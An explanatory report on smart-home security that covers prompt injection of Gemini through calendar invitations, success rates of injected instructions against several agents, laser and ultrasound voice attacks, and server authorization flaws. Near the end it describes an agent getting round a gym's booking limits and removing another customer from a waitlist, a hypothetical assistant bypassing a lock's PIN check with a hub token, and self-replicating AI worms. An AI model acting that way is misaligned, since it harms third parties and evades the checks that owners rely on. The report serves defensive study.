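Hardy's remedy of separate credentials is harder to apply here because an AI model receives the owner's question and the stranger's invitation as one sequence of text, with no dependable way to separate the owner's authority from the stranger's.

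In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares hidden commands with an older attack on websites. In SQL injection, someone types a database command into a form that asks for something else, such as a name, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats a name as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent separation, because they only predict the next piece of text. He calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks the flaw may never be fully fixed. Designers should therefore assume that anyone whose text the model reads might get to use its tools.

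### An invitation that opened a window

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need*, tested this on three Google assistants that used Gemini: the web app, the phone app and Google Assistant. They attacked only their own accounts and devices.

The researchers, acting as attackers, needed only the victim's email address to send a calendar invitation with instructions for Gemini in its title. Gemini fetched the title only when the victim asked about upcoming events. The instructions were to wait for an ordinary reply, such as "thank you", and then use Google Home. When the victim thanked Gemini, it opened the window. Other invitations made Gemini turn on the boiler and the lights in the same way.

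Google had designed Gemini to make this difficult. A central model, the orchestrator, plans the work and gives parts of it to specialised agents for the calendar, email, Google Home and other services. The calendar agent can't start the Google Home agent, and each agent's working text is private. But the calendar agent has to report its results to the orchestrator, and those results included the attacker's title, so the instructions reached the one component that could call Google Home. Because of the delay, the window opened just after the user had typed something, so it would have looked like a response to the user.

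An owner who opened the calendar might have noticed the strange title, but people ask an assistant about their day so they don't have to open it.

Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds by email. The attack is easiest with the first setting, and Nassi and colleagues think most people have never changed it. Accepting only known senders would stop many strangers, but probably not a former partner or a colleague. Even the strictest calendar setting wouldn't prevent every attack, because the researchers also used emails and shared documents.

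The attack in the experiment opened a window rather than a door. Google's certification rules require a PIN for both, but the paper doesn't mention one, so the window's connection may not have required it. The same attack should fail against a lock whose server requires a PIN that Gemini can't find.

The window, boiler and lights were three of the paper's 14 scenarios, which fall into five classes:

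| Class | Scenarios, with the paper's risk rating |
|---|---|
| Misleading Gemini within one conversation | Abusive messages (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Planting something in its long-term memory | Disinformation (low) |
| Misusing the tools of the agent that read the text | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
| Starting a different agent | Opening a window (critical), turning on a boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
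| Starting other apps on the phone | Downloading a file (medium), locating the user (high), streaming video of the user (critical), leaking meeting titles (very high), leaking emails (critical), a self-spreading worm (critical) |

The evidence is stronger for some of these attacks than for others. The memory attack was another researcher's work, and the researchers inferred from their other results that phishing and the worm would succeed. They recorded videos of their demonstrations but gave no success rate, so the study shows that these attacks could work on a real product, but not how reliably.

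### Scoring the opened window

To rate the scenarios, Nassi and colleagues adapted a method for assessing security risks in cars. It combines a likelihood score with an impact score. The likelihood score is the average of six factors, each from 0 to 3, with higher numbers meaning an easier attack. For the opened window, the scores are:

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | A laptop or phone is enough |
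| Expertise | 2 | The attacker needs roughly the skills of a computing graduate |
| Opportunity | 3 | The attack can happen at any time |
| Knowledge | 2 | The attacker needs the victim's email address |
| Preparation | 3 | It takes less than a day |
| User's involvement | 2 | The user only has to do something common, such as ask about meetings |

The average is

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 15/6 = 2.5.

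Anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely", the highest category.

The paper defines an attack's overall impact as the worst of four ratings. For an open window, it rates the financial loss as negligible and the disruption as minor, since somebody can easily close it. It rates the harm to safety as severe because a burglar could climb in, and the harm to privacy as critical because someone could photograph the resident, so the overall impact is critical. In the paper's matrix, a very likely attack with critical impact is a critical risk.

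On its own, the possibility of a burglary would have led to a rating of only "very high". It seems odd to rate photographs taken through a window as more serious than a burglar inside the house, although the final rating is high either way.

According to the paper, 73% of the threats it analysed pose a high to critical risk. But only 10 of the 14 threats it lists are in that range, which is 71%. The published figure would fit 11 out of 15, perhaps because the video-streaming attack appears twice, once by calendar and once by email. This discrepancy is trivial, but the percentage has bigger problems.

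"Very likely" on this scale means the attack is easy, not that many people will attempt it. The six factors don't cover whether the victim owns a motorised window connected to Google Home, and most people don't own one. A burglar would also need to know the address and be nearby when the victim happened to thank the assistant.

Nearly all the scenarios have the same likelihood score, so their ratings depend mainly on impact. With that score, even a "moderate" impact, which the paper defines to include turning on a boiler or turning off the lights, produces a high risk. If only "very high" and "critical" ratings counted, the share would fall to 6 out of 14, or 43%.

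Small changes to the likelihood matter less. Lowering every scenario's likelihood by one point would reduce the window's average to 2.33 and its risk to "very high", but the same 10 scenarios would still rate high or above.

The researchers also chose which scenarios to include, so the 73% isn't the proportion of attacks that pose a serious risk, or of users who face one. The demonstrations are much more convincing than the percentage because they show that someone with a laptop and an email address could make a widely available assistant operate devices in another person's home.

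### Google's defences and the attacks that followed

The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025 and gave it 90 days before they published. In its reply, printed in the paper, Google called the techniques "theoretical", which understates attacks the researchers had filmed. But Google also said it had made Gemini ask for confirmation before more kinds of risky action, including controlling devices, and had improved its handling of suspicious links. It also deployed classifiers, which are separate models that look for malicious instructions and filter them out.

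Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes two more layers. Google surrounds the text Gemini reads with reminders to stick to the user's task, and it notifies users when it has blocked something. The reminders are prompt rules, so they have the weaknesses described earlier. Nassi and colleagues report that the defences were either missing or ineffective when they ran their experiments.

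For a house, the confirmation is probably the most useful of these defenses because it can stop a command to open a window, whatever Gemini has read. Removing suspicious links helps prevent data leaks but doesn't block such commands. The confirmation still depends on the owner giving the right answer.

Nassi and colleagues also estimated how much a combination of defences would help. These include asking for confirmation when an action follows text from outside, limiting how many agents one request can start, and comparing what the assistant would do with and without the outside text. If the two differ, the assistant has to ask the user.

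They assumed that an attacker would then need expert knowledge of AI, a cluster of specialised processors, details of how the defences work and months of preparation. The likelihood score becomes

(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 7/6 ≈ 1.17.

This counts as "unlikely" and reduces the risk of the opened window from critical to medium. The category ends at 1.2, so one more point on any factor would make the attack "moderately likely" and the risk high again. The researchers didn't try to break these defences, so the lower rating depends on their assumptions about what an attacker would need.

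Later events suggest that they were too optimistic, at least about the defences Google used. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* describes a follow-up attack by SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, that used ordinary message notifications and could again control devices through Google Home. SafeBreach reported it to Google in August 2025, about two months after Google had supplied its reply for the paper, and Google fixed it in mid-November. Yair knew the system unusually well, so other attackers might have taken longer.

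SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports that the security company Miggo used a calendar invitation to make Gemini summarise a user's private meetings and put the summary where the attacker could read it. Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it. In *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites*, Çıtak (2026) reports Miggo's explanation that Google's separate detection model missed the invitation's text because it looked harmless.

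Hidden commands are a serious problem in the home because most home commands look harmless. An owner might well put "open the window at six" in their own calendar. A classifier given only the words can't distinguish an owner's command from a burglar's, so it also needs the source of the text.

Google no longer suggests that a complete fix is close. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026), who works on AI security at Google, says indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Google now manages confirmations and limits on combining tools through a central policy engine, which it can update faster than it can retrain a model. Gavish says further training has made attacks on Gemini less successful, but gives no figures. Schneier (2025) is more pessimistic. In *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*,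 a comment on the calendar study, he says there is no way to block these attacks as a class without new fundamental science.

When the model is fooled, the damage depends on what it can do at that moment. David C recommends a principle from an online discussion between two developers: when a model reads text from someone, its authority should drop to that person's. After reading a stranger's invitation, the example household's assistant would have no authority over the house, because the stranger has none. It could still list the day's events, but it couldn't open anything.

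The drawback is that the assistant could no longer read "plumber, 10 am" in an emailed invitation and unlock the door on its own. The owner would have to approve the visit separately. Keeping strangers out is worth this small inconvenience, and some researchers have designed agents that separate trusted from untrusted text to keep more of the convenience.

### Instructions in the room

A home assistant with a camera and microphone can pick up instructions that nobody sent to it. Someone on television might say "turn off the lights", or a message on a screen might look like a command. In both cases, the assistant perceives the scene correctly but wrongly concludes that its user wants something done. Attacks on the microphone are a separate problem.

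*PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) staged 19 scenes in a home with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television. Two were still images that tested whether a model could tell if a room was occupied. The other 17 were video clips, each with a possible action, such as turning off a light or raising an emergency alert. The model was supposed to act in three of the clips and not in the other 14.

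The researchers compared AI models with simple detectors, such as a program that reacts to a wake word. They did not run the detectors but noted what each would be expected to do. This gave the following results for a selection of the systems:

| System | Acted when it shouldn't have | Acted when it should have |
|---|---|---|
| Simple detectors (expected) | 14 of 14 | 3 of 3 |
| Vision model, shortest prompt | 0 of 14 | 0 of 3 |
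| Vision model with speech transcripts | 4 of 14 | 0 of 3 |
| Three specialist roles combined | 0 of 14 | 0 of 3 |
| Two models, with a third deciding | 1 of 14 | 1 of 3 |

The vision model with the shortest prompt resisted every false command, but it also ignored every genuine reason to act. One of the three scenes showed a real fall, and none of the AI systems raised the alarm. The specialist combination reached 82% accuracy, the highest of the AI systems, by blocking everything. An assistant like that would ignore commands on the television, but it would also fail to raise the alarm if the lodger fell on the stairs.

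Giving the models more information didn't reliably help. The speech transcripts contained errors and made the vision model less safe. In another test, the researchers gave the model 64 or more video frames, each with less detail, and it acted in a scene with a false instruction that it had previously blocked.

Zhang and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for example by having a physical sensor detect a possible fall and an AI model rule out false alarms. They calculate that choosing the better of the detectors and the vision model for each clip would give the right answer in 16 of 17. This is an upper limit, because they have not built a system that makes this choice.

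The study is too small to show how well any model resists injected commands. Only three scenes tested commands from a screen or a television. If a model blocks all three, and they are treated as a random sample, its true failure rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63, or 63%,

at the usual 95% confidence level. The scenes were also mostly accidents waiting to happen, not attempts by a determined attacker to deceive the model.

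### How often the attacks succeed

*CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides much more data on deliberate attacks, although its tests involve offices instead of homes. The tests used OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers and can connect to their files and email.

The researchers wrote 120 cases across five kinds of work, including finance, healthcare and law. In each case, the agent spent up to 64 turns on ordinary tasks and came across the attacker's text in an email from an apparently trusted sender, on a web page, or in a "skill" file, which tells the agent how to do a particular job. An attack counted as a success only if the agent completed the harmful action. The researchers ran each case three times and used the majority result.

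| Model | Overall | Web page | Email | Skill file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 20.0% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.8% | 45.0% | 60.0% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 67.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% | 90.0% |

Even the safest model completed two out of every five attacks. All five models were most vulnerable to skill files, which makes sense because an agent is supposed to follow them. Downloading a stranger's skill for controlling the heating may be riskier than letting an assistant read a stranger's web page.

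The kind of action mattered too. Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded login credentials or carried out a destructive action, but it leaked data in 65% of the relevant cases. It is unclear which of these an unlock command would resemble, but opening a door is a routine task for a home assistant and destroys nothing, so a model might not treat it as forbidden.

The same model's overall rate also differed between agent programs, at 40.0% in OpenClaw, 45.8% in NemoClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot. The NemoClaw and Nanobot percentages are consistent with 24 cases per type of attack, while OpenClaw had 40, so different cases may explain some of the gap. Still, an owner can't judge a home assistant by its model alone.

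Longer conversations made the attacks more successful. In a sample of only eight financial cases, the success rate against Sonnet 4.6 rose from 50% after 10 turns to 77.5% after 64. The exact figures are doubtful, since 77.5% of eight isn't a whole number. If the pattern is real, it complicates Sun and colleagues' advice to warm agents up with ordinary tasks, because the warm-up could also make an agent more willing to trust a harmful instruction in an email.

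An attacker may not need to give the assistant an instruction, because a false statement may be enough. In three otherwise similar cases, Sonnet 4.6 was suspicious when a web page told it to change a record, but accepted a false statement that two records didn't match and repeated it in a report. Three cases can't establish a general rule, but the same weakness would clearly endanger the example household. "Plumber, 10 am" isn't a command, but if the assistant believes it, the owner's own instruction to let in tradespeople will lead it to open the door.

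These percentages are not direct estimates of the risk in homes. Wei and colleagues repeatedly refined their attacks, so the rates reflect skilful attempts rather than typical ones. The tests included no locks or other home devices, and newer models may behave differently.

### Attacks outside research

Wei and colleagues cite a report from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, that found indirect prompt injection on real websites. But none of these studies or news reports describes such an attack on a real home. The Hacker News (2026) says there is no evidence that anyone used SafeBreach's notification attack outside research.

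This is mildly reassuring and has plausible explanations. Most burglars can get through a window without an AI model, and few homes have a window that an assistant can open. But a successful attack could also be hard to recognise, because the log might record only that the owner's assistant opened the window just after the owner thanked it.

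## Spoken commands and the problem of who is speaking

A man in Springfield, Missouri, controlled his lights, television and front-door lock through an iPad Pro in his living room. According to Digital Trends, his neighbour showed him how easy it was to get in by asking Siri to unlock the front door. The neighbour spoke hardly louder than normal, and the door unlocked.

The iPad had no passcode, so Siri couldn't require one, and nothing else in the setup checked who was speaking or where they were. The owner objected that he was using the iPad the way Apple marketed it, and that nobody wants to call out to Siri and then walk over to type a code. His objection was reasonable, but he removed the lock anyway and could no longer let in his dog walker while he was at work.

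A microphone turns vibrations into a voltage, and software searches that voltage for words. A match for "unlock the front door" shows only that the voltage had the right pattern. The words could have come from the owner, a visitor, a television or someone shouting through the letterbox. Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Light Commands* that smart speakers in effect treated anyone nearby as legitimate and relied on walls, locked doors and closed windows to keep everyone else away.

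Between 2017 and 2022, researchers found several ways to get commands past those barriers or deliver them without anyone in the room hearing. Their results apply to devices from that period, and current ones may respond differently.

### Light and ultrasound

Sugawara and colleagues sent commands with a laser, showing that a microphone can produce a signal without any sound. The small microphones in smart speakers contain a thin membrane and a chip that measures its movement. The researchers varied the laser's brightness in the pattern of a recorded voice and aimed it at the hole above the microphone. The light produced a current in the chip, which the device processed as if it were sound. When they covered the chip with opaque resin, light on the membrane still produced a signal, probably by making the membrane vibrate.

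The researchers tested 17 devices and counted an attack as successful only if the device recognised four different commands, usually including "open the garage door", three times in a row. With a 5-milliwatt laser, the legal limit for a laser pointer in the United States, a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus recognised the commands from 110 metres away, the full length of the test corridor. Phones and tablets needed more power, and even at 60 milliwatts the range was only 5 to 20 metres. In a more realistic test, the researchers aimed the laser from a bell tower at a Google Home on an office windowsill 75 metres away, and the commands got through a closed double-glazed window.

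The attacker needs a clear view of the microphone and careful aim, so moving the smart speaker away from the window is an easy and effective defence. Sugawara and colleagues told Google, Amazon, Apple and August about the problem before they published. They suggested covers that block light, and software that compares the signals from a device's microphones, since a narrow beam reaches only one of them. Their paper reports no fixes by the manufacturers.

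Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, used ultrasound, which is too high for people to hear. Devices filter out ultrasound before they look for words, but the microphone distorts the signal first. An ideal microphone's output would be proportional to the incoming signal s. A real one adds a little of its square:

output = A·s + B·s².

Suppose m is the recorded voice and the attacker plays an ultrasonic tone of frequency f whose strength follows it, so that s = (1 + m) cos(2πft). The squared term then becomes

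B·s² = (B/2)(1 + m)² [1 + cos(4πft)].

The filter removes everything at ultrasonic frequencies and leaves (B/2)(1 + 2m + m²). This contains B·m, a copy of the original voice, along with some distortion. The software therefore receives an ordinary-sounding command that the people in the room can't hear.

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 devices in a laboratory and reached them from 2 to 175 centimetres away. An Amazon Echo recognised "open the back door" from 165 centimetres. In *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), Song and Mittal reached an Echo from more than two metres and an Android phone from more than three. Sugawara and colleagues report that another team reached 7.6 metres with 61 loudspeakers. *Alexa versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022) lists a related attack, SurfingAttack, which sends the ultrasound through a solid object instead of the air.

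These distances make ultrasound less useful to a burglar in the street than to someone who can hide a loudspeaker in the house. Background noise also weakens the attack. An Apple Watch carried out an inaudible command every time with office noise, but only 30% of the time with street noise.

Hardware made a large difference too. The iPhone 4s was vulnerable from 175 centimetres, while the iPhone 6 Plus recognised none of the test commands and responded only to the wake phrase, from 2 centimetres. Devices with several microphones can also detect inaudible commands, because ultrasound fades faster than audible sound. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023), a survey, reports that a system called EarArray did this with 99% accuracy. It is unclear whether any manufacturer has adopted it.

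### A speaker that answers its own questions

Esposito and colleagues made an Echo Dot respond to commands from its own loudspeaker, so they needed no extra one. They streamed the device a synthetic voice saying the wake word and a command, and its microphones picked up the sound.

The attacker first had to get the Echo to play the audio. Someone left alone with it for about 25 seconds could pair a phone by Bluetooth, without a PIN, and reconnect later. In tests at three homes, the researchers reconnected from outside every time, through one or two walls and from 3 to 8 metres away. A former guest or a dishonest tradesperson could attack this way. A stranger could instead try to get the owner to open a malicious radio "skill", Amazon's name for an Alexa app.

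The commands turned off lights in 14 of 15 attempts. The researchers list unlocking a front door among the possible actions, but they tested only lights. People in the same room always heard the commands, but nobody farther away than the next room did.

Alexa sometimes asked for confirmation, so the researchers added a "yes" to the recording about six seconds after the command. Spoken confirmation helps when the assistant has misheard somebody, but it does very little to stop an attacker who can already speak to the device.

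Amazon told Threatpost that it had fixed the remote version of the problem, which involved skills. The Bluetooth version still worked at the time.

### When a model interprets the sound itself

Older assistants turn speech into text and then interpret the text. Some newer AI models take in an encoded form of the sound itself, including tone of voice, background noise and other people talking. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the security of agents built on models that process audio.

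Direct access to sound can help a system tell whether someone is addressing it. One system in the survey judges this while processing the audio, without relying on a transcript. But access to sound also gives attackers more to manipulate. Researchers have weakened models' refusals by changing the accent or speaking style of a harmful request, which a safety filter that reads only a transcript would miss. An agent with long-term memory might also store a visitor's remark and later treat it as the owner's wish.

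Wang and colleagues describe the central problem with a short formula. From a sound, the agent estimates the speaker ŝ and the intended listener d̂. A policy P then decides whether to allow an operation u in the context c:

decision = P(ŝ, d̂, u, c).

The correct decision would use the true speaker s* and the true listener d*:

correct decision = P(s*, d*, u, c).

A security failure occurs when the agent allows something it should forbid. This can happen even if the policy is perfect. In the example household, the cleaner might ask the agent to unlock the door on a Wednesday, and the software might mistake her voice for the owner's. Or the owner might say "just unlock the front door" to a friend on the phone, and the agent might recognize the owner's voice correctly but treat the remark as a command.

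Recent experiments test parts of this problem. SH-Bench examines whether a model can follow the intended speaker while keeping what bystanders say private, and VoxPrivacy found that models made mistakes about what to reveal to which speaker. *Mind the GAP* found that models refused a harmful request in words but still made the forbidden tool call. An assistant that controls a lock could similarly say that it can't open the door while unlocking it.

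Few of these experiments follow an attack from a spoken command to a physical action, so there is little evidence about how often an audio agent would open a door for the wrong person. Wang and colleagues also find that the controls on agents' tools rarely take the speaker's identity into account. The sample Alexa command described earlier does not take it into account either.

### Voice recognition

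An obvious remedy is to make the assistant recognise the owner's voice. When Sugawara and colleagues tested Google Home and Alexa speakers, unfamiliar voices couldn't buy anything but could unlock doors. The speakers used voice recognition to personalise their answers, and presumably blocked purchases because an unfamiliar voice wasn't linked to an account to charge. Esposito and colleagues say that Alexa doesn't use voice training to restrict actions, because there are known ways to fool voice recognition.

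Phones and tablets checked the speaker's voice, but the Apple and Google devices in the laser study checked it only during the wake phrase. One person could say "Hey Siri" and another could give the command. An attacker would therefore need to imitate only the owner's wake phrase, which could be taken from a recording of the owner asking the device about the weather.

Even a recording was sometimes unnecessary. Sugawara and colleagues trained two Apple and two Android devices on a woman's voice, then tried the 18 English voices of an online text-to-speech service and found one that worked on each device. Zhang and colleagues had earlier woken Siri with 35 of 89 synthetic voices (39%). But they had trained Siri on a synthetic voice, and other synthetic voices may resemble it more closely than a person's voice would.

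None of those ready-made voices was meant to imitate the owner. Voice cloning, which uses recordings of a person to generate new speech that sounds like them, should be harder to detect. Better recognition may keep up with it, but an owner can't change their voice the way they can change a leaked PIN. A stricter check would also reject the real owner more often, such as when they have a cold.

### Spoken codes

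A spoken code doesn't depend on the speaker's voice, so a cloned voice is no use without the digits. Its main weakness is that the owner has to say it aloud. A lodger in the hall can overhear it, and a recording will work until the owner changes the code. Sugawara and colleagues add that requiring the same code for more commands gives eavesdroppers more chances to hear it.

Malicious software can also ask for the code. Esposito and colleagues built a skill that imitated Alexa and passed people's questions on to the real service. In the three homes, it captured all 41 commands people gave. Only one participant switched the device off, and the others blamed the slow replies on a bug.

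A short code also needs a limit on wrong guesses. In the laser study, the August Smart Lock Pro accepted unlimited attempts through Google Assistant. A program with a synthetic voice needed about 13 seconds for each guess, so trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would take

10,000 × 13 seconds ≈ 36 hours.

The program tried codes until it reached the right one, and the door opened. Alexa allows only three wrong attempts, so someone guessing a four-digit code at random has a 0.03% chance of getting it right. Limiting attempts matters far more than whether the code has four digits or five.

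### Phones and proof of presence

If the owner has to confirm on an unlocked phone, a spoken command alone can't open the door. A recording or an overheard code won't unlock the phone, provided that the phone has a passcode and doesn't accept a voice in its place. The iPad in Missouri didn't meet this condition. The owner can still approve a bad request out of habit, and a cloned voice could fool them. For example, someone who sounds like the lodger might call, claiming to have lost their keys, and ask the owner to open the door.

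Proof of presence can mean proof that a living person is speaking or proof that a particular phone is nearby. A liveness test checks for a living speaker, for example by looking for low frequencies that a loudspeaker produces and a human voice doesn't. If it works, it stops recordings and cloned voices, but it doesn't stop a guest from giving commands. A phone key proves that a particular phone is at the door, which is better evidence of permission, although it doesn't prove who is holding the phone. Detecting the owner's phone somewhere in the house is much weaker evidence, because the owner could be asleep upstairs while a visitor gives the commands.

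| Check | Does a replayed recording defeat it? | Does a cloned voice? | Does overhearing? | Does a guest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice recognition | Often, unless the software detects loudspeakers | It can | Only if the listener records the owner | Not usually, if the system refuses unknown voices |
| Fixed spoken code | Yes, if the recording includes the code | Not without the code | Yes | Yes, if the guest has heard the code |
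| Confirmation on an unlocked phone | No | Not directly, but it may fool the owner | No | Only with access to the unlocked phone |
| Liveness test | Not if the test works | Not if the test works | Not by itself | Yes |
| Phone key at the door | No | No | No | Only with the owner's phone |

For the example household, voice is good enough for the lights and for locking up at night. A spoken request could start unlocking the door, and the owner's phone or watch could complete it. This would be a burden for a resident who can't easily handle either device. A spoken code with a strict limit on wrong guesses may be a reasonable compromise for them, as long as they can say it where nobody else will hear.

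## Flaws in locks and servers, and AI systems that find them

Someone who can send commands straight to a lock doesn't need the owner's voice, phone or PIN. The permission prompt on the owner's phone and the PIN check each apply only to commands that pass through them, so neither helps if the lock maker's server accepts commands from strangers, or if a fault in the lock lets someone bypass the server.

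An owner who has given an app too much access, as described earlier, can take some of it back. But the owner never granted the access that a flaw allows and usually can't see it, so they can do little except install the maker's update.

### One vacuum's token, thousands of vacuums

In early 2026, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal built a remote-control app so he could drive his new robot vacuum, a DJI Romo, with a PlayStation controller. When he connected the app to DJI's servers, roughly 7,000 vacuums responded, according to The Verge's report *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* (2026).

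Popular Science reports that the token Azdoufal had used for his own vacuum also gave him live camera feeds, microphone audio and maps from homes in 24 countries, and that the vacuums' internet addresses revealed roughly where they were. The Verge's reporter watched a live demonstration in which the vacuums sent their serial numbers every three seconds, along with details such as which rooms they were cleaning.

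DroneXL (2026) traces the flaw to the broker through which DJI's vacuums and apps exchange messages. A broker is a server program that sorts messages into named topics and passes them on to subscribers. In Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, DJI's broker authenticated Azdoufal by checking that his token was genuine, but it skipped authorization, the check on which topics he was entitled to. Any customer with a valid token could therefore subscribe to everyone's topics.

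The missing check is short. This is a simplified illustration, not DJI's code:

```
handle_request(token, device, action):
    user = look_up(token)
    if user is unknown:
        refuse

    if device not in devices_of(user):    # the missing check
        refuse

    perform(action, device)
```

A lock maker's server would need another line of code to check whether the user may perform the requested action at that time, since a cleaner might be allowed to open the door on Tuesdays but not on Wednesdays. If one request can name many devices, the server has to check the user's permission for each one.

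DJI told Popular Science that it had found the problem itself in late January and installed fixes automatically on 8 and 10 February. Android Authority's *How one guy accidentally hacked all a company's robot vacuums* (2026) says DJI closed the main hole but other flaws remained, including a way to bypass the PIN that protects a vacuum's camera feed.

If a lock maker's server had the same flaw, anyone who bought one lock might be able to open other customers' doors. The PIN that Google requires wouldn't help, because the intruder wouldn't be going through Google. The app route to a lock like Nuki's should be safer because of the encryption described earlier.

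The missing check also makes a stolen token more dangerous, because the thief can reach every customer's devices instead of just one customer's. Fortune (2026), writing about the DJI case, cites a report by the security company Thales in which 67% of organisations that had suffered attacks on their cloud systems named credential theft as a technique. That figure is about companies rather than homes, but it is relevant here because lock makers run cloud systems.

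### A lock that misses the news

A server's decision may be correct but never reach the lock. In *Smart Locks*, Ho, Leung and colleagues (2016) studied five home locks and found that some could miss a revocation while offline.

As with PINs stored on a lock, the lock and the server can get out of sync. If the owner removes a former lodger in the app, a Bluetooth lock without a bridge receives the change only through a phone that comes near it. If the next phone belongs to the former lodger, the lock may open.

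A bridge that keeps the lock online mostly solves this. The maker could also issue phone keys that expire after a day unless the server renews them, so that a missed message does less damage. However, a current lodger whose phone had been without reception for a day would then be locked out. These locks are ten years old, and newer ones may work better, but some version of this trade-off applies to any lock that checks keys offline.

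### A panel that controls a building

Office and apartment buildings often use a control panel to read people's cards and unlock the doors. In 2022 researchers at the security company Trellix found eight vulnerabilities in one such panel, the LNL-4420, which HID makes and Carrier distributes. Vice reports that the flaws gave them full control of the panel, so they could lock and unlock doors and bypass the monitoring. The building's own records might therefore not have shown the intrusion.

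An attacker would first have to get into the building's computer network, which is a real obstacle. But Sam Quinn, one of the researchers, said that once they were inside the network, "there would be nothing stopping us". Even an accurate list of the people allowed through the door would not keep an attacker out.

Carrier and HID produced patches. Building managers can also put the panels on a separate network, so a virus on an office computer can't reach them. Quinn said disabling the panel's network interface would have prevented all the attacks, though managers presumably then couldn't control the panel remotely.

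An attacker who controls a panel can do harm without opening a door, by locking people in or out. Vice mentions that a group of pro-Ukrainian hackers claimed to have broken into the network of the Russian video service RuTube and locked people inside its server rooms. The hackers seem to be the only source for this.

### When an AI model looks for the flaw

All of these flaws can exist and be exploited without AI. AI can still make a break-in more likely in three ways, which need different defences. An attacker can use it as a tool, an agent can go past a limit while doing what its user asked, or an AI system can spread from device to device without human direction.

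Azdoufal wasn't an attacker, but his case is evidence of how AI can help people find flaws. He used Claude Code to analyse DJI's app and work out how it communicated with the servers. DJI says it had already found the flaw, which existed independently of the AI. With the AI's help, Azdoufal came across it when he only wanted to play with his vacuum. He was a software engineer, so the case doesn't prove that a complete beginner could have done the same.

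A model's refusal to help hackers probably wouldn't have prevented this, because controlling a vacuum you own is a harmless request. People can also remove the refusals, as a WIRED reporter did in September 2026 with a powerful open-source model. He then used it to try to hack the devices in his own home. AInauten's *I Let an AI Agent Hack All My Gadgets*, a summary of his article, says that the model found vulnerabilities in his devices, broke into a PC, and then gave him instructions for making everything more secure. The test covered only one home, and a burglar couldn't always use the vulnerabilities that a model reports.

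Removing the refusals doesn't seem to require much skill. Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* quotes Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp tests AI models, as saying that "basically any strategy you Google for removing safeguards from a model works". He was talking about open-weight models, which people can download and alter.

Makers of obscure devices used to be partly protected because few people would bother to take their apps apart. AI tools weaken that protection, even when the device is no worse than before. The same tools can also help an owner find an old hub with a default password, or help a lock maker test its server before a customer does. But an attacker needs only one lock that somebody forgot to update, so the maker has to find and fix each serious flaw and get the update onto every door.

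### The gym booking

In August 2026 an Australian man, whom the press called Andrew, asked his AI assistant to book his morning gym classes using OpenClaw, the agent program from Wei and colleagues' tests. Information Age reported that the agent found a way round the gym's booking restrictions and booked classes months in advance. Andrew then asked whether it could also move him up a waitlist. The agent removed the person in first place and told him he had moved from fourth to third.

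Andrew asked the agent to undo this, and it replied that it couldn't add the other customer back.

The gym's software had much the same flaw as DJI's. Its server reportedly didn't check that a booking belonged to whoever asked to cancel it. The pseudocode above, with "booking" in place of "device", would have stopped the agent regardless of the model's reasoning.

The story rests on Andrew's account, and many readers were sceptical because he works for a company that sells AI products. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes the trigger as an innocuous request to book a sold-out class. The request to jump the queue was less innocent, so he is partly responsible, but he seems not to have known that the agent would do it by removing somebody else.

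Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from the top laboratories would usually refuse to do this kind of thing. He may be right, but a model can easily miss the harm in cancelling a gym booking or granting a polite request to unlock a door.

Something similar could happen at the example household's front door. Suppose the owner tells the assistant to let the cleaner in, and the lock maker's server refuses because the request has no PIN. If the assistant treats the refusal as an obstacle, it might find the hub's token and send the command straight to the bridge. The owner would be pleased that the door had opened, and might never learn that the assistant can now open it without a PIN.

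If a lock or server has a flaw, an agent that is given a task and refused access may exploit it, even though no attacker has chosen this house. An owner with no bad intentions can therefore set off an attack on somebody else's system, or on their own.

### Models that copy themselves

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. Ordinary worms follow fixed instructions, so they fail on devices that their programmers didn't plan for. An AI model might work out what to do with an unfamiliar device.

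Euronews (2026) reports that in May the research group Palisade had AI models break into computers, copy themselves and use the copies to attack more machines. Palisade had planted the security flaws that the models exploited. Scientific American describes another AI worm, which researchers built from a freely available model and kept in an isolated virtual environment.

On 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, warned in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across cheap household devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes. Such a system would have no central point where it could be switched off.

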